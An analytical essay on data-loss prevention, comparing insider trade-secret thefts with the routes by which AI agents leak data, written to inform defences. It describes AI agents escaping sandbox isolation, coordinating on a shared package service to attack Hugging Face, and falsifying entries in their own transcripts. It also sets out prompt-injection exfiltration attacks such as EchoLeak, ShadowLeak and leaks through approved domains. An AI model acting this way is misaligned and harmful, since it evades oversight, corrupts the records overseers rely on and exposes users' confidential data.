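To make it look as if Ding was at work in the United States, a colleague also scanned his badge at a Google entrance on three days that December. If Ding was logging in from China on those days, the scans could have set off Google's automatic alert for accounts that connected from one place while the owner's badge opened a door in another. The indictment doesn't mention any such alert, and investigators learned of the scans from camera footage, after they already knew about the start-up.

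Neither the indictment nor the press accounts of the trial explain what the DLP system checked, so why it missed the uploads is unclear. A PDF made from copied notes still contains the original sentences, so fingerprints of the source documents should have matched any long passage, though not a diagram. A rule that relied on labels would have been less likely to catch the uploads, because pasting text into a note generally leaves the file's label behind. The labelling may also have been poor. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury that some of the 105 documents at issue carried no confidentiality notice and that over 160,000 employees could open many of them. The lawyers were arguing that Google hadn't protected its secrets, so they had good reason to make the labelling sound bad. On this evidence,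 Ding got past one company's DLP setup, which doesn't show that content inspection in general would have failed.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

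In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge was weighing Ding's intentions, not Google's security, but it is discouraging that such a disorganized theft went unnoticed for so long.

### Xiaoqing Zheng's sunrise

Xiaoqing Zheng, who designed turbine seals for General Electric (GE), encrypted GE's files and then hid them inside pictures, a technique called steganography. The pictures still open and look normal.

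GE had already learned in 2014 that Zheng had copied 19,020 files to an external drive, according to a memo by CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer security team. Zheng told GE that he had deleted them, according to *Were GE trade secrets hidden in photo headed for China?* (Behr, 2018). GE restricted the use of USB drives in 2016 or 2017, and Zheng reportedly switched to encryption.

According to Judge Nardini's appeals court opinion in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), Zheng emailed a picture of bamboo shoots from his GE account to his personal one in June 2017, with three encrypted files hidden inside. In October he sent another email with two more pictures that had files hidden in them. The opinion's account of the investigation doesn't suggest that GE noticed either email at the time.

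The case began in November 2017, when FBI agents in Cincinnati working on an unrelated investigation discovered that Zheng had given a talk on turbines at a university in Nanjing that summer. The FBI suspected that the talk contained GE's proprietary information and told the company. GE then examined his computer and found more than 400 files that he had encrypted with AxCrypt, a program he had downloaded himself. GE's director of cyber security testified that he had never before seen an employee encrypt files on a GE computer.

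GE couldn't read the files, so in June 2018 it secretly installed software that recorded Zheng's screen whenever he did certain things, such as run AxCrypt. About three weeks later, it recorded him encrypting 40 files on the design and testing of seals, hiding them in a picture of a sunrise, and emailing the picture to himself with the subject line "nice view". A jury convicted him in March 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. He received 24 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*. He lost his appeal in 2024.

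Code and Dagger's *Engineer Allegedly Hid Stolen Files in Sunset Photo* credits Zheng's encryption program with attracting GE's attention, but omits the FBI's earlier tip. The encryption stood out only once someone had a reason to examine his computer. It was then very useful to GE as a sign that something was wrong and as a trigger for the recording. The recording worked because it captured Zheng's actions before the files became unreadable. Product B's file check worked in the Swiss test for the same reason.

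GE could have had that trigger much earlier. If its head of cyber security had never seen an employee encrypt files, an alert on unapproved encryption software would presumably have produced few false positives. The alert might have caught Zheng before the first picture left the company, without anyone having to recognise a turbine drawing.

### What a capable thief can and can't be stopped from doing

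Critics of DLP argue that inspecting outgoing data cannot work against a capable adversary. They are right about data that the thief encrypts before sending. Well-encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, which the thief and the recipient share but the filter doesn't have. The filter therefore can't distinguish a turbine drawing from a family photograph encrypted in the same way, and has to let both through or block both.

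Blocking both is more practical than it sounds, because software can recognise data that looks random. One common measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value $i$. If all 256 values are equally common, $H$ is 8 bits per byte, the maximum. Encrypted files come very close to that, while plain English text usually falls between 4 and 5. Unfortunately, zip archives and JPEG photographs also come close to 8. The software can identify most of those by their format and open them, and then hold whatever it still can't explain.

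That would probably have stopped a bare AxCrypt file, but not the photograph, which opened normally and was in a format where high entropy is normal. According to the criminal complaint against Zheng, as quoted by Code and Dagger, a person checking his email would have seen only a photograph of a sunset, unless they knew where to look in its code. The Swiss researchers mention a subtler approach, hiding information in the timing of web requests or the order of their parts, and they knew of no product that claimed to detect it.

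The usual reply is that most leaks are accidents, and nobody encrypts a file by accident to get it past a filter. The evidence for "most" is thinner than the confidence with which people repeat it. The Swiss researchers cite a 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for the statement that negligence and system glitches cause about half of data breaches. Small accidents may never make it into such a count, so the true share could well be higher. Suppose it is half, and that a product catches 80 per cent of accidents and no deliberate thefts. It then stops

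$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4$$

or 40 per cent of all leaks. That may be well worth paying for, provided that the buyer understands that the other 60 per cent includes every theft.

A second reply is that obstacles make theft harder. Zheng's case gives this some support. In 2014 he took 19,020 files with a USB drive, while the two picture emails that the court describes in most detail carried three and 40 files. He may have become choosier, but hiding files in photographs is slow, and he had to install a conspicuous program to do it. Ding's case gives less support, because he took more than 1,000 files in a year even though copying documents into a notes program is tedious. Neither man was the sort of adversary the critics have in mind. A thief who used an approved encryption tool and gave no talks in Nanjing or Beijing might not have appeared in any court record.

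### An agent changes the form of everything it reads

In the Swiss test, data that left by ordinary browsing was easy to detect because nobody had altered it beyond recognition. But agents routinely reword what they read, so fingerprinting can miss even an innocent summary, as in the Harlow Foods example. An agent's innocent leak can therefore be as hard to detect as data that someone disguised on purpose.

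Disguising data is also weaker evidence of theft when an AI agent does it. The complaint against Zheng argued that his encryption and steganography had no apparent purpose except concealment. That was a reasonable inference about a turbine engineer, but an agent that writes code may compress folders, encode images in base64 because a web service expects it, or run an encryption library because someone asked for a login page. An alert for such behavior might have gone off once in years among GE's engineers but could go off all day among these agents. A company could still use the alert for an agent with a narrow job that doesn't require encryption, such as answering customers' questions about deliveries.

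The lesson about checking early applies only partly to agents. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of the file read is the tool result, which Anthropic's inference hooks can send to a company's DLP server. At that point the document is still in its original words, so fingerprints can match it. Product B could treat a file read as an attempted leak because a browser opens a file mainly to upload it. But an agent may open fifty confidential files to answer one question from someone entitled to the answer. Blocking those reads would stop the work, and allowing them doesn't control where the information goes next.

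The early check runs on the original text before the recipient is known, and by the time the recipient is known and the late check runs, the agent may have altered the text. Product B could manage with the early check alone, but I doubt that either check is enough by itself for most agents. The company needs to connect the two, for example by holding an agent's messages to outsiders once the agent has read a registered document. Information-flow control does this systematically by tracking data from the moment the agent reads it.

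Deliberate concealment is harder to detect in an AI agent than it was in Zheng's case. Zheng had to run AxCrypt, and GE could watch for that. A language model can reword information or put it in a form that filters miss as it writes the message, without running a separate program that would trigger an alarm. Effort is also a weaker deterrent, because the tedium of copying 1,000 documents might discourage an employee but not an agent.

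Companies have an advantage over the defenders in the Swiss test, who had to assume that malware had already taken over the computer, because a company decides what privileges its agent gets. If the agent runs in a restricted environment with the monitor outside it, the agent is closer to the insider who has only a browser, and checks on what it reads can still work. If the agent has administrator rights on the machine that runs the DLP software, it has the same power over that software as the malware did.

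## Where the monitor sits, and how data leaves by another route

A company can inspect only the data that passes one of its control points, and each control point covers only some of the routes out. Several employees who stole data used a route their employer wasn't watching, in some cases after the employer had closed an easier one. AI agents have different routes, some of which run through computers the company doesn't own.

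### What each control point covers

Software on the user's computer covers the most routes. It can check a file when a program opens it, copies it to a USB drive or sends it to a printer. But it runs only on machines the company manages, which leaves out phones and home laptops, and a user with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. A clipboard check is narrower. It can compare copied text with the company's rules and record which program the text is going into, but it misses file uploads and figures an employee reads in one window and types into another.

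A network gateway covers every computer behind it. Since browsers now encrypt almost all web traffic, the gateway has to decrypt the traffic before it can inspect it, which it does by standing in for the website:

1. The company installs its own certificate on each work computer, so that browsers there trust the gateway.
2. When an employee opens a website, the gateway answers in the site's place and sets up an encrypted connection with the browser.
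3. The gateway opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.
4. It decrypts what the browser sends, inspects it, encrypts it again and passes it on.

Some apps accept only their own maker's certificate and stop working under this arrangement, so administrators exempt them. They often exempt banking and medical sites too, to protect employees' privacy. The gateway can usually still record where exempt traffic went and how much there was, but it can't inspect the content.

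Many cloud services also have an interface through which a customer's monitoring software can list stored files and who has access to them. This can reveal that an employee shared a confidential spreadsheet with an outsider from a home computer, which the other control points would miss. However, the software often finds the spreadsheet only after the employee has shared it, and can check only the company's own accounts. If the employee copies the spreadsheet to a personal account with the same service, the company has no right to look there.

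A control point can also stop working without anyone noticing. In 2017, intruders spent 76 days inside the network of the credit bureau Equifax and took data on about 148 million people, according to a December 2018 staff report by the US House Oversight Committee. They sent the data out over ordinary encrypted connections. Equifax had a device to decrypt and inspect this traffic, but a certificate the device needed had expired. The committee put the lapse at 19 months, while the Government Accountability Office, citing Equifax officials, said the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. When staff installed a new certificate on 29 July 2017, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

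The device had failed open, meaning it let traffic through without inspecting it. If it had blocked the traffic, customers would have complained and someone would presumably have renewed the certificate that day. Failing open is an understandable choice, since few companies want an expired certificate to take down a website, but they then need another way to notice the fault. One easy way is to send a fake customer record past the monitor every week and check that an alert appears. Running the same test through an agent would show whether an older DLP policy leaves out Microsoft's agents.

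### Fifty thefts

*An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) counts the routes by which data left in 50 thefts of trade secrets, source code and similar material. The cases come from a database of insider crimes kept by CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Route | Cases | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
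| Work email | 15 | 30% |
| Removable media, such as CDs and USB drives | 15 | 30% |
| Remote network access | 14 | 28% |
| Laptop taken off site | 10 | 20% |
| Paper and other physical removal | 4 | 8% |
| Web upload or other file transfer | 3 | 6% |

The counts for each route add up to more than 50 because some thieves used several routes. At most 30 of the thefts involved email or removable media, so perfect monitoring of both would still have missed at least 20. In seven of the 15 email cases, the thief also took data another way, most often on a laptop. Hanley and colleagues suggest that an analyst who suspects someone of stealing by one route should check the others.

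Theft by remote access is the hardest of the three main routes to detect from the activity alone, because the thief logs in from home and downloads files just as an honest colleague would. In one case, a company forgot to close the accounts of two contract programmers when their contracts ended. The programmers, who both believed they owned the programs they had written, logged in and downloaded the source code.

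These percentages come from a selected sample and don't describe insider theft in general. Hanley and colleagues chose 50 of the 64 thefts of intellectual property then in the database because those 50 had probably left traces on a computer or network, which partly explains why paper is so rare. The database also contains only publicly reported cases. In a survey they cite, respondents said their organisations had handled 72 per cent of insider incidents internally, without police or lawyers.

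The mix of routes was already changing when the study came out. Thieves who used removable media had mostly used CDs before 2005, and then moved to USB sticks and external drives. Only three of the 50 uploaded files over the internet, and all three were among the more technically skilled. By 2022 Linwei Ding needed no special skill to upload Google's files to a personal cloud account. Removable media is still in use too. According to a Justice Department court document, an engineer named Gong, who managed the design of circuits for infrared sensors, moved more than 3,600 files to a flash drive and two external hard drives on 16 days in March and April 2023. Such cases show that people still use a route, but not how common it is.

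### After the company closes one exit

Morgan Stanley's brokerage used technology that stopped employees from copying data to removable storage and from visiting certain categories of website, according to the National Law Review's summary of a 2016 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Galen Marsh, a financial adviser there, still sent customer data to his home server through his own website.

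This kind of web filter uses a list that sorts websites into categories, such as gambling or web mail. Marsh's site was "uncategorized", and the filter let employees visit uncategorized sites. This gap is predictable, because hardly anyone but the owner visits a personal website, so a list is unlikely to include it. Blocking all uncategorized sites would have stopped Marsh but would also have blocked each new supplier's site until somebody approved it.

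The SEC's *Morgan Stanley Failed to Safeguard Customer Data* (2016) says that Marsh took data on about 730,000 accounts between 2011 and 2014. Third parties then probably hacked his server, and some of the data appeared online with an offer to sell more. Morgan Stanley found it during a routine internet search in December 2014. The firm paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

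The SEC mainly criticized the two internal web portals that Marsh had taken the data from, and its press release doesn't mention the filter. According to *New SEC Enforcement Action Gives Force to Ongoing Safeguards Requirements* (Gray, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), neither portal restricted Marsh to his own customers, and the firm had never tested the access rules in the ten years since it created them. The firm also didn't monitor what employees did in the portals. The SEC was right to focus on the portals, because a record of the reports Marsh ran there would have exposed him however he then sent the data out.

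Intel's 2025 lawsuit alleges that a former engineer, Luo, found another way to copy files within a week of being blocked. According to ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files*, Luo learned on 7 July that he would lose his job at the end of the month. Intel alleges that he later tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external hard drive and that its controls blocked the transfer. Five days after that, he allegedly tried again with a network storage device and succeeded. Over the next four days he allegedly copied nearly 18,000 files, some marked "top secret". These remain allegations, and in March 2026 Luo asked the court to dismiss the case, saying Intel hadn't properly notified him of it, according to Law360's *Intel Corporation v. Luo*.

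A network storage device holds disks, like an external drive, but a computer treats it as a file server, so a rule written for USB drives may not apply to it. This probably explains what Intel describes, though it hasn't been confirmed. Intel detected and investigated the later copying, but the earlier blocked attempt raised no alarm, according to ITPro. An alarm would have given Intel five days' warning about an employee who was about to leave. Similarly, Xiaoqing Zheng at GE reportedly turned to encryption after the company restricted USB drives.

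An employee can also photograph the screen with a phone, and the photograph doesn't pass through the laptop's software, the clipboard, the gateway or the company's cloud accounts. The screen capture that the US government requires on computers holding national security information would show which documents the employee had open, but it wouldn't show the phone. To prevent this, a company has to keep phones out of the room or limit what appears on the screen.

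### The routes open to an agent

An agent's routes depend on the tools it has. A monitor could check most of them somewhere, but not all in the same place.

| Route | How data can leave | Where a monitor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The agent includes data in a request to a website | The network exit of the machine that sends the request |
| Links and images in the agent's answer | The link or image address contains data, which leaves when someone clicks or the app loads the image | The app that displays the answer |
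| Code execution | A program that the agent runs opens its own connections | The edge of the environment the code runs in |
| Messages | The agent emails or posts to the wrong person | The tool call, before the message goes out |
| Connected services | The service receives everything in the tool call and may pass it on | The tool call, but nothing after it |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that it later uses for someone else | The memory store, when the agent reads from it |
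| Other agents | An agent without internet access passes data to one that has it | The messages between agents, and any storage they share |

Images are the least obvious of these routes. A browser or app loads an image by contacting its web address. If an agent's answer includes an image whose address contains a customer's name, whoever runs the server at that address receives the name.

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and puts confidential details into an image address in its answer. The app then tries to load the image without the employee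 having to click anything.

Microsoft let Copilot's answers load images only from a list of approved domains, which didn't include the attacker's. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and the researchers sent their request through it. Microsoft's server made the final connection to the attacker, so a customer's gateway would at most have recorded one more connection to Teams.

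Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a precursor to EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. A planted email made Copilot put inbox data into a link, but the data leaked only if the user clicked it. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. This is blunt but effective, because it removes the route and doesn't rely on recognising bad links. DLP at the tool call wouldn't help with this type of leak, because the data leaves in the answer. Anthropic's inference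 hooks, in the version described earlier, don't check the final answer either.

### Approved destinations

The Teams service was a flaw in one product, but approving traffic by domain has a more general weakness, because a domain name identifies a service and not the account that receives the data. By default, the tool that lets Claude run code could connect only to a short list of domains, mostly sources of software packages. The security researcher Embrace The Red's post *Claude Pirate* pointed out that the list also included Anthropic's API. Anyone can open an account there, so a hijacked agent could send files to an attacker's account without contacting an unapproved domain. Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) reported that the security company Prompt Armor had found the same weakness in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

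Employees can use the same gap, as Ding did with his personal Google Cloud account. A list of permitted domains can't distinguish a company account from anyone else's, so a monitor has to decrypt the request and check which account it uses.

An agent that can run code can send data by routes that a web monitor may not cover. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic fixed a flaw in June 2025 that let a hijacked coding agent leak data in address lookups. A computer uses these lookups to find the numerical address behind a website's name, normally before any web traffic starts. A tool call that runs a script is also hard to judge in advance, because the monitor has to work out what the script will do. A check at the edge of the environment where the script runs doesn't have to predict this, but it does have to cover every type of connection.

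An agent can also run entirely on its provider's computers. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, searches the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which a planted email made the agent find an employee's name and address in the inbox and send them to a website the researchers controlled. Both the agent and its browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so the data never crossed the customer's network on its way out, and DLP software on the laptop or at the gateway had nothing to inspect.

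Radware sells security products, including one for agents, and its reported success rate of 100 per cent came only after many failed attempts. But the point about visibility depends on where the agent ran, not on that figure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also notes that the customer's records might contain no trace of the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. A customer can limit which accounts an agent of this kind connects to, but can otherwise inspect only what the provider makes available.

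### The message board of July 2026

OpenAI's test agents found a route through an internal package service meant to keep them off the internet. They were taking a cybersecurity test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI intended to cut off from the internet and from one another. When the agents needed to install software, the service downloaded it for them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in an earlier training run left a note in this service on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI says such communication often began when one agent saved a note to use later and another found it.

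The package service didn't keep its users' activity separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used it as a message board in July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The service also had its own internet connection, and agents exploited flaws in it to make it send requests for them. OpenAI's technical report calls this their main way out to the public internet.

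OpenAI had several warnings before it stopped the test. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised them that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity then overloaded the package service, and OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service in early July. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the early July response didn't yet understand the board's significance. It stopped the test in response to an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

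Blocked tasks seem to have driven much of this. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In early May, before the first note, another agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open without internet access, and it tried to break into the package service to get them. If Intel's account is right, Luo looked for another device because he wanted the files for himself. The agent with the spreadsheet was only trying to finish its work, so a company can't assume that only a hijacked or disloyal agent will look for a way around a block.

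METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases it saw were small, but they show that a record of an agent's tool calls is reliable only if the agent can't alter it.

Unlike typical office assistants, these agents had the task of breaking into software, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. OpenAI says that its production setup can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100, and that the automatic review in its products would have flagged many of the agents' actions. Those are the company's own results, obtained after the incident. But the first notes on the board required no hacking, because OpenAI had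 given the agents a shared password for writing to the package service. Any company whose agents share a writable folder has a similar route.

### One interface for everything

An agent acts through a program outside the model, so in principle every route by which it could send data out can pass through one interface, where a monitor could check them all. No employer has that much control over an employee, who can carry a laptop out of the building or photograph a screen with a phone.

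Some companies are trying to build this for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), who all work for technology vendors, propose in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that every tool call be forced through a gateway that runs DLP checks and keeps a full record. Their account of how people use MCP shows why such a gateway may not cover everything.

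Employees can connect an agent to new services themselves. A product manager might link one to email, customer support tickets and the company's database in an afternoon, without asking the security team. If those connections don't go through the gateway, the gateway has no record of them. Some MCP tools also run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages with it directly, so a network monitor never receives them. An agent that runs commands on an employee's laptop may also be able to copy files to any USB drive plugged into the machine.

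Even a gateway that receives every tool call can't monitor what the tool does with the data. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP tool for Postmark, an email service, that secretly sent attackers a copy of every email. The agent's request would have looked normal, with the right recipient and text, because the tool added the copy afterwards. To catch this, a company would have to check the tool's outgoing traffic or vet the tool before anyone used it.

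A single interface is therefore realistic for an agent with a narrow job that runs in an environment the company controls, with a fixed set of vetted tools and no other network connection. A delivery-query agent that can only look up orders and send one kind of reply might qualify. A general assistant that runs partly on a laptop, partly on a provider's servers and partly in services that employees have added is closer to the human case, so the company needs several control points. The lesson from Morgan Stanley's portals also applies, because a record kept by the database would show what the agent took even if nobody had anticipated how the data would leave.

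A company can also use the weekly test with a fake customer record to find missing control points. It can tell a test agent to send the record out by each route in turn, note which attempts raise an alert, and repeat this whenever someone adds a tool.

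## Looking for unusual behaviour

Behaviour analytics can catch a leak even if the company doesn't recognise a disguised file or watch the route by which it leaves. The software learns how each person normally works and raises an alert when that changes. At GE, for instance, Xiaoqing Zheng's use of an encryption program would have stood out whatever he encrypted. But honest employees can also set off alerts, for example when they join a new project or come back from leave.

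### How a behaviour profile works

Researchers at the University of Oxford built a tool called CITD (Corporate Insider Threat Detection) with support from the British government. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Insider-threat detection*, describe how it works:

1. The tool collects logs of activity such as emails, file access and USB use, and links each entry to a user.
2. It builds two profiles for each user, one from that person's own history and one from everybody in the same role, so that it can compare an accountant with other accountants.
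3. It calculates daily features, such as the number of files the user opened for the first time. It then groups features that might change together during an attack. To look for exfiltration, it might combine file activity with network use.
4. It measures how far each day lies from the user's normal days, which it learned over a training period of, say, 30 or 60 days.
5. It raises alerts and passes them to an analyst.

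With a single feature, step 4 is simple:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is today's value, $\mu$ is the average over the training period and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the value normally varies. If an engineer opens 20 new files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 60 new files is 8 standard deviations above average.

When there are many features, some overlap. For example, someone who opens more files usually downloads more data too. CITD therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to replace overlapping features with a few combined ones, and then measures distance from normal using those.

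Some of the tool's alerts come from fixed rules, such as one that flags a user connecting from two distant places at once. Others come from the distance measure, and are orange between one and three standard deviations and red above three. The tool also looks for unusual patterns among the alerts, to catch an employee whose behaviour is slightly abnormal for a week but never dramatically so.

In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues ran an earlier version of the tool on file-access logs from a technology company with 16,000 employees, one of whom had admitted to acting maliciously in the autumn of 2014. The tool produced 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people for September and October. None of the insider's alerts was severe, but on 29 September the insider set off all twelve of the tool's measures, and nobody else set off so many different ones in so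 short a time.

This is encouraging, but the researchers knew there was an insider, and they found the telling pattern only by examining that person's alerts. All twelve measures also came from the same file-access logs, so one burst of downloads could set off most of them.

### Three companies, one identified insider

Erola and colleagues later spent six months at each of three multinationals, which they call A, B and C.

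| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | IT services | Energy | Energy |
| Users | 4,330 | 19,786 | 33,542 |
| Main data | Email, USB, decryption and file logs | Mostly alerts from other security tools | Email and USB logs |
| Anomaly alerts per day | About 360 | About 3,700 | About 2,350 |
| Insiders identified | None known, none found | One of eight staged | Nobody could check |

A knew of no past insider attacks, so the researchers could only ask its security analysts to assess the alerts. One employee had 54 alerts in two days for email, files and USB devices, and the pattern looked like exfiltration. The analysts judged these alerts to be false positives, although according to the study they also couldn't establish whether the behaviour was malicious. When the researchers trained the tool on 60 days of data instead of 30, a different person had the most alerts, because most of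 the first person's unusual activity now fell in the training period.

The fixed rules also revealed that someone at A had decrypted more than 35,000 files, which the analysts had never noticed. The employee had been copying non-sensitive files to other drives for legitimate reasons. The analysts still thought the tool's alerts were worth investigating.

B's staff acted out eight insider attacks, modelled on ones they had seen, while appearing to work normally. The tool identified one attacker, who set off five red alerts on a day when nobody else set off more than two. It had no chance of catching the other seven, because either B hadn't supplied the relevant data or the attack fell within the training period. But a company with the same gaps in its data would miss real attacks too. The researchers had also designed some measures for B's scenarios. Using only those cut the alerts to 378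 a day, but a company can't design measures for an attack it hasn't thought of.

Because of privacy concerns, C didn't let its analysts comment on individual alerts, so nobody knows whether any were right. The tool flagged about 88 per cent of C's users in one month, so its alerts did little to narrow the search.

Erola and colleagues included many measures to find out which were useful, and this inflated the number of alerts. They consider about 300 alerts a day reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. Organisation A got more than that with about a fifth as many people. Because real thefts are rare, nearly all alerts will be false even with a much better tool.

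### Why the thresholds did not transfer

The researchers used A's email rules at C with higher limits, but still got far more alerts than at A. One rule flagged anyone who sent more than 1,000 emails in a day, a limit they chose because lower ones had flagged too many people. C had nearly eight times as many users as A, which must explain part of the difference. Erola and colleagues attribute the difference to C's culture, in which people send many emails, often with large attachments.

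Limits based on standard deviations adjust to each person, but they had a similar problem. A limit of three standard deviations had worked well on synthetic data. If behaviour followed a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the days beyond one standard deviation would also be beyond three. But A had 14,840 red alerts and only 5,698 orange ones. The comparison is rough because the tool combines several features, but real work clearly comes in much larger bursts than a bell curve allows.

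Better information about employees might have helped. None of the three companies had a usable record of who did which job, so the researchers had to treat everybody as having the same role, and comparing people with their colleagues revealed nothing of interest. Many logs recorded a computer's network address but not its user. One company's security vendor asked the company to pay for access to the company's own data.

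### Tests with planted insiders

An earlier system, *elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007), had much of the information that CITD lacked. It used an employee directory, project lists and email contacts to judge whether someone's searching, browsing, downloading and printing fitted their job. One of its 76 detectors detected people printing on another floor, perhaps to keep colleagues from finding the pages in the tray. Such printing was rare enough to be a useful signal, since 32,475 of the 34,279 documents printed in six weeks went to a printer on the user's own floor.

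Elicit combined the detectors' results into one probability that the user was a malicious insider. In simplified form, it multiplied the odds:

$$\frac{P(M \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{P(\text{not } M \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid M)}{P(a_i \mid \text{not } M)}$$

where $M$ means that the user is malicious and $a_i$ is the result from detector $i$. Suppose a thief is four times as likely as an honest employee to print on another floor, and ten times as likely to search for the word "proprietary". If both detectors raise an alert, the odds go up by a factor of 40. Multiplying in this way assumes that the two alerts are separate pieces of evidence. If one unusual assignment explains both, the result exaggerates the danger.

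To test Elicit on a corporate network, a red team (people who play the attackers) acted out thefts based on real spy cases. Elicit detected the thieves on 16 of the 19 days they were active, while flagging an average of 23 innocent users a day out of 1,548. It missed one thief, who took software from an internal store, because its designers had written the detectors for documents. The published results exclude two other thefts because a wrong setting had sent the traffic around the sensors. Elicit caught five of the six thieves in those results, or five of eight if the two excluded thefts count as misses. Administrative staff made up 10 per cent of the users but caused 39 per cent of the false alarms, because their ordinary work involved many documents from many departments.

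The US defence research agency DARPA organised a larger test. Monitoring software recorded about 1,000 actions a day for each of 5,500 employees at a real company. Every month a red team added fictional plots to some employees' records, and researchers had to find the plots without knowing what they were. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, reports that about 0.08 per cent of user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained planted activity.

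Goldberg, Young and colleagues report 16 months of results in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*. Twelve detectors each came first in at least one month, and nobody could have known in advance which to trust. One that did best in May 2013 was worse on average than an automatic combination of several detectors. In 13 of the 16 months, that combination came within 5 per cent of the best detector's score or beat it. It also usually beat detectors the researchers had designed for particular kinds of plot.

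The combination scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious day ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. Even with an AUC of 0.9, the average malicious day ranks below a tenth of the innocent ones. A month had about 150,000 user-days, so about 15,000 innocent days would come first.

Analysts only have time for the top of the list, and the AUC can be a poor guide to how many malicious days appear there. In September 2012, one of Senator and colleagues' detectors had an AUC of 0.97 but put only two malicious days in its top 50, while another with an AUC of 0.81 put nine there. In October, the red team planted three conspirators who planned to form a rival company. The planted activity was only about half a per cent of what they did that month, yet the best detector ranked one of their days 13th. An analyst who started from that day could probably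 have found the other conspirators, but only if they had chosen the right detector.

### The same task with different intentions

A red team's plots show what its members think a thief would do. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation where Elicit began, has also run experiments in which it asked ordinary employees to steal information. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) traces these experiments to the work on Elicit. The paper also explains that tighter access controls aren't enough because a dishonest employee may need the information for work.

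In the first experiment, Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, gave 61 employees the same research task but one of two stories. In one, they were gathering information for an important team at work and hoped for promotion. In the other, they had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere on condition that they brought inside information with them. The job-leavers took a "grab and go" approach, making more searches and keeping whole documents. They handed over an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the other group, who read, selected and organised what they found. The job-leavers also split their work into more sessions and used cached copies of pages, apparently to avoid the monitoring.

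In the 2021 experiment, 150 employees had to get sensitive information out of MITRE's live network. According to MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), one group was sending it to a government customer as part of their job, and a second was sending it to a competitor and trying not to get caught. A third group had the second group's task and expert knowledge of cyber security. Sensors recorded what everybody did during the week of the task and the weeks before and after, and researchers then interviewed participants about their decisions.

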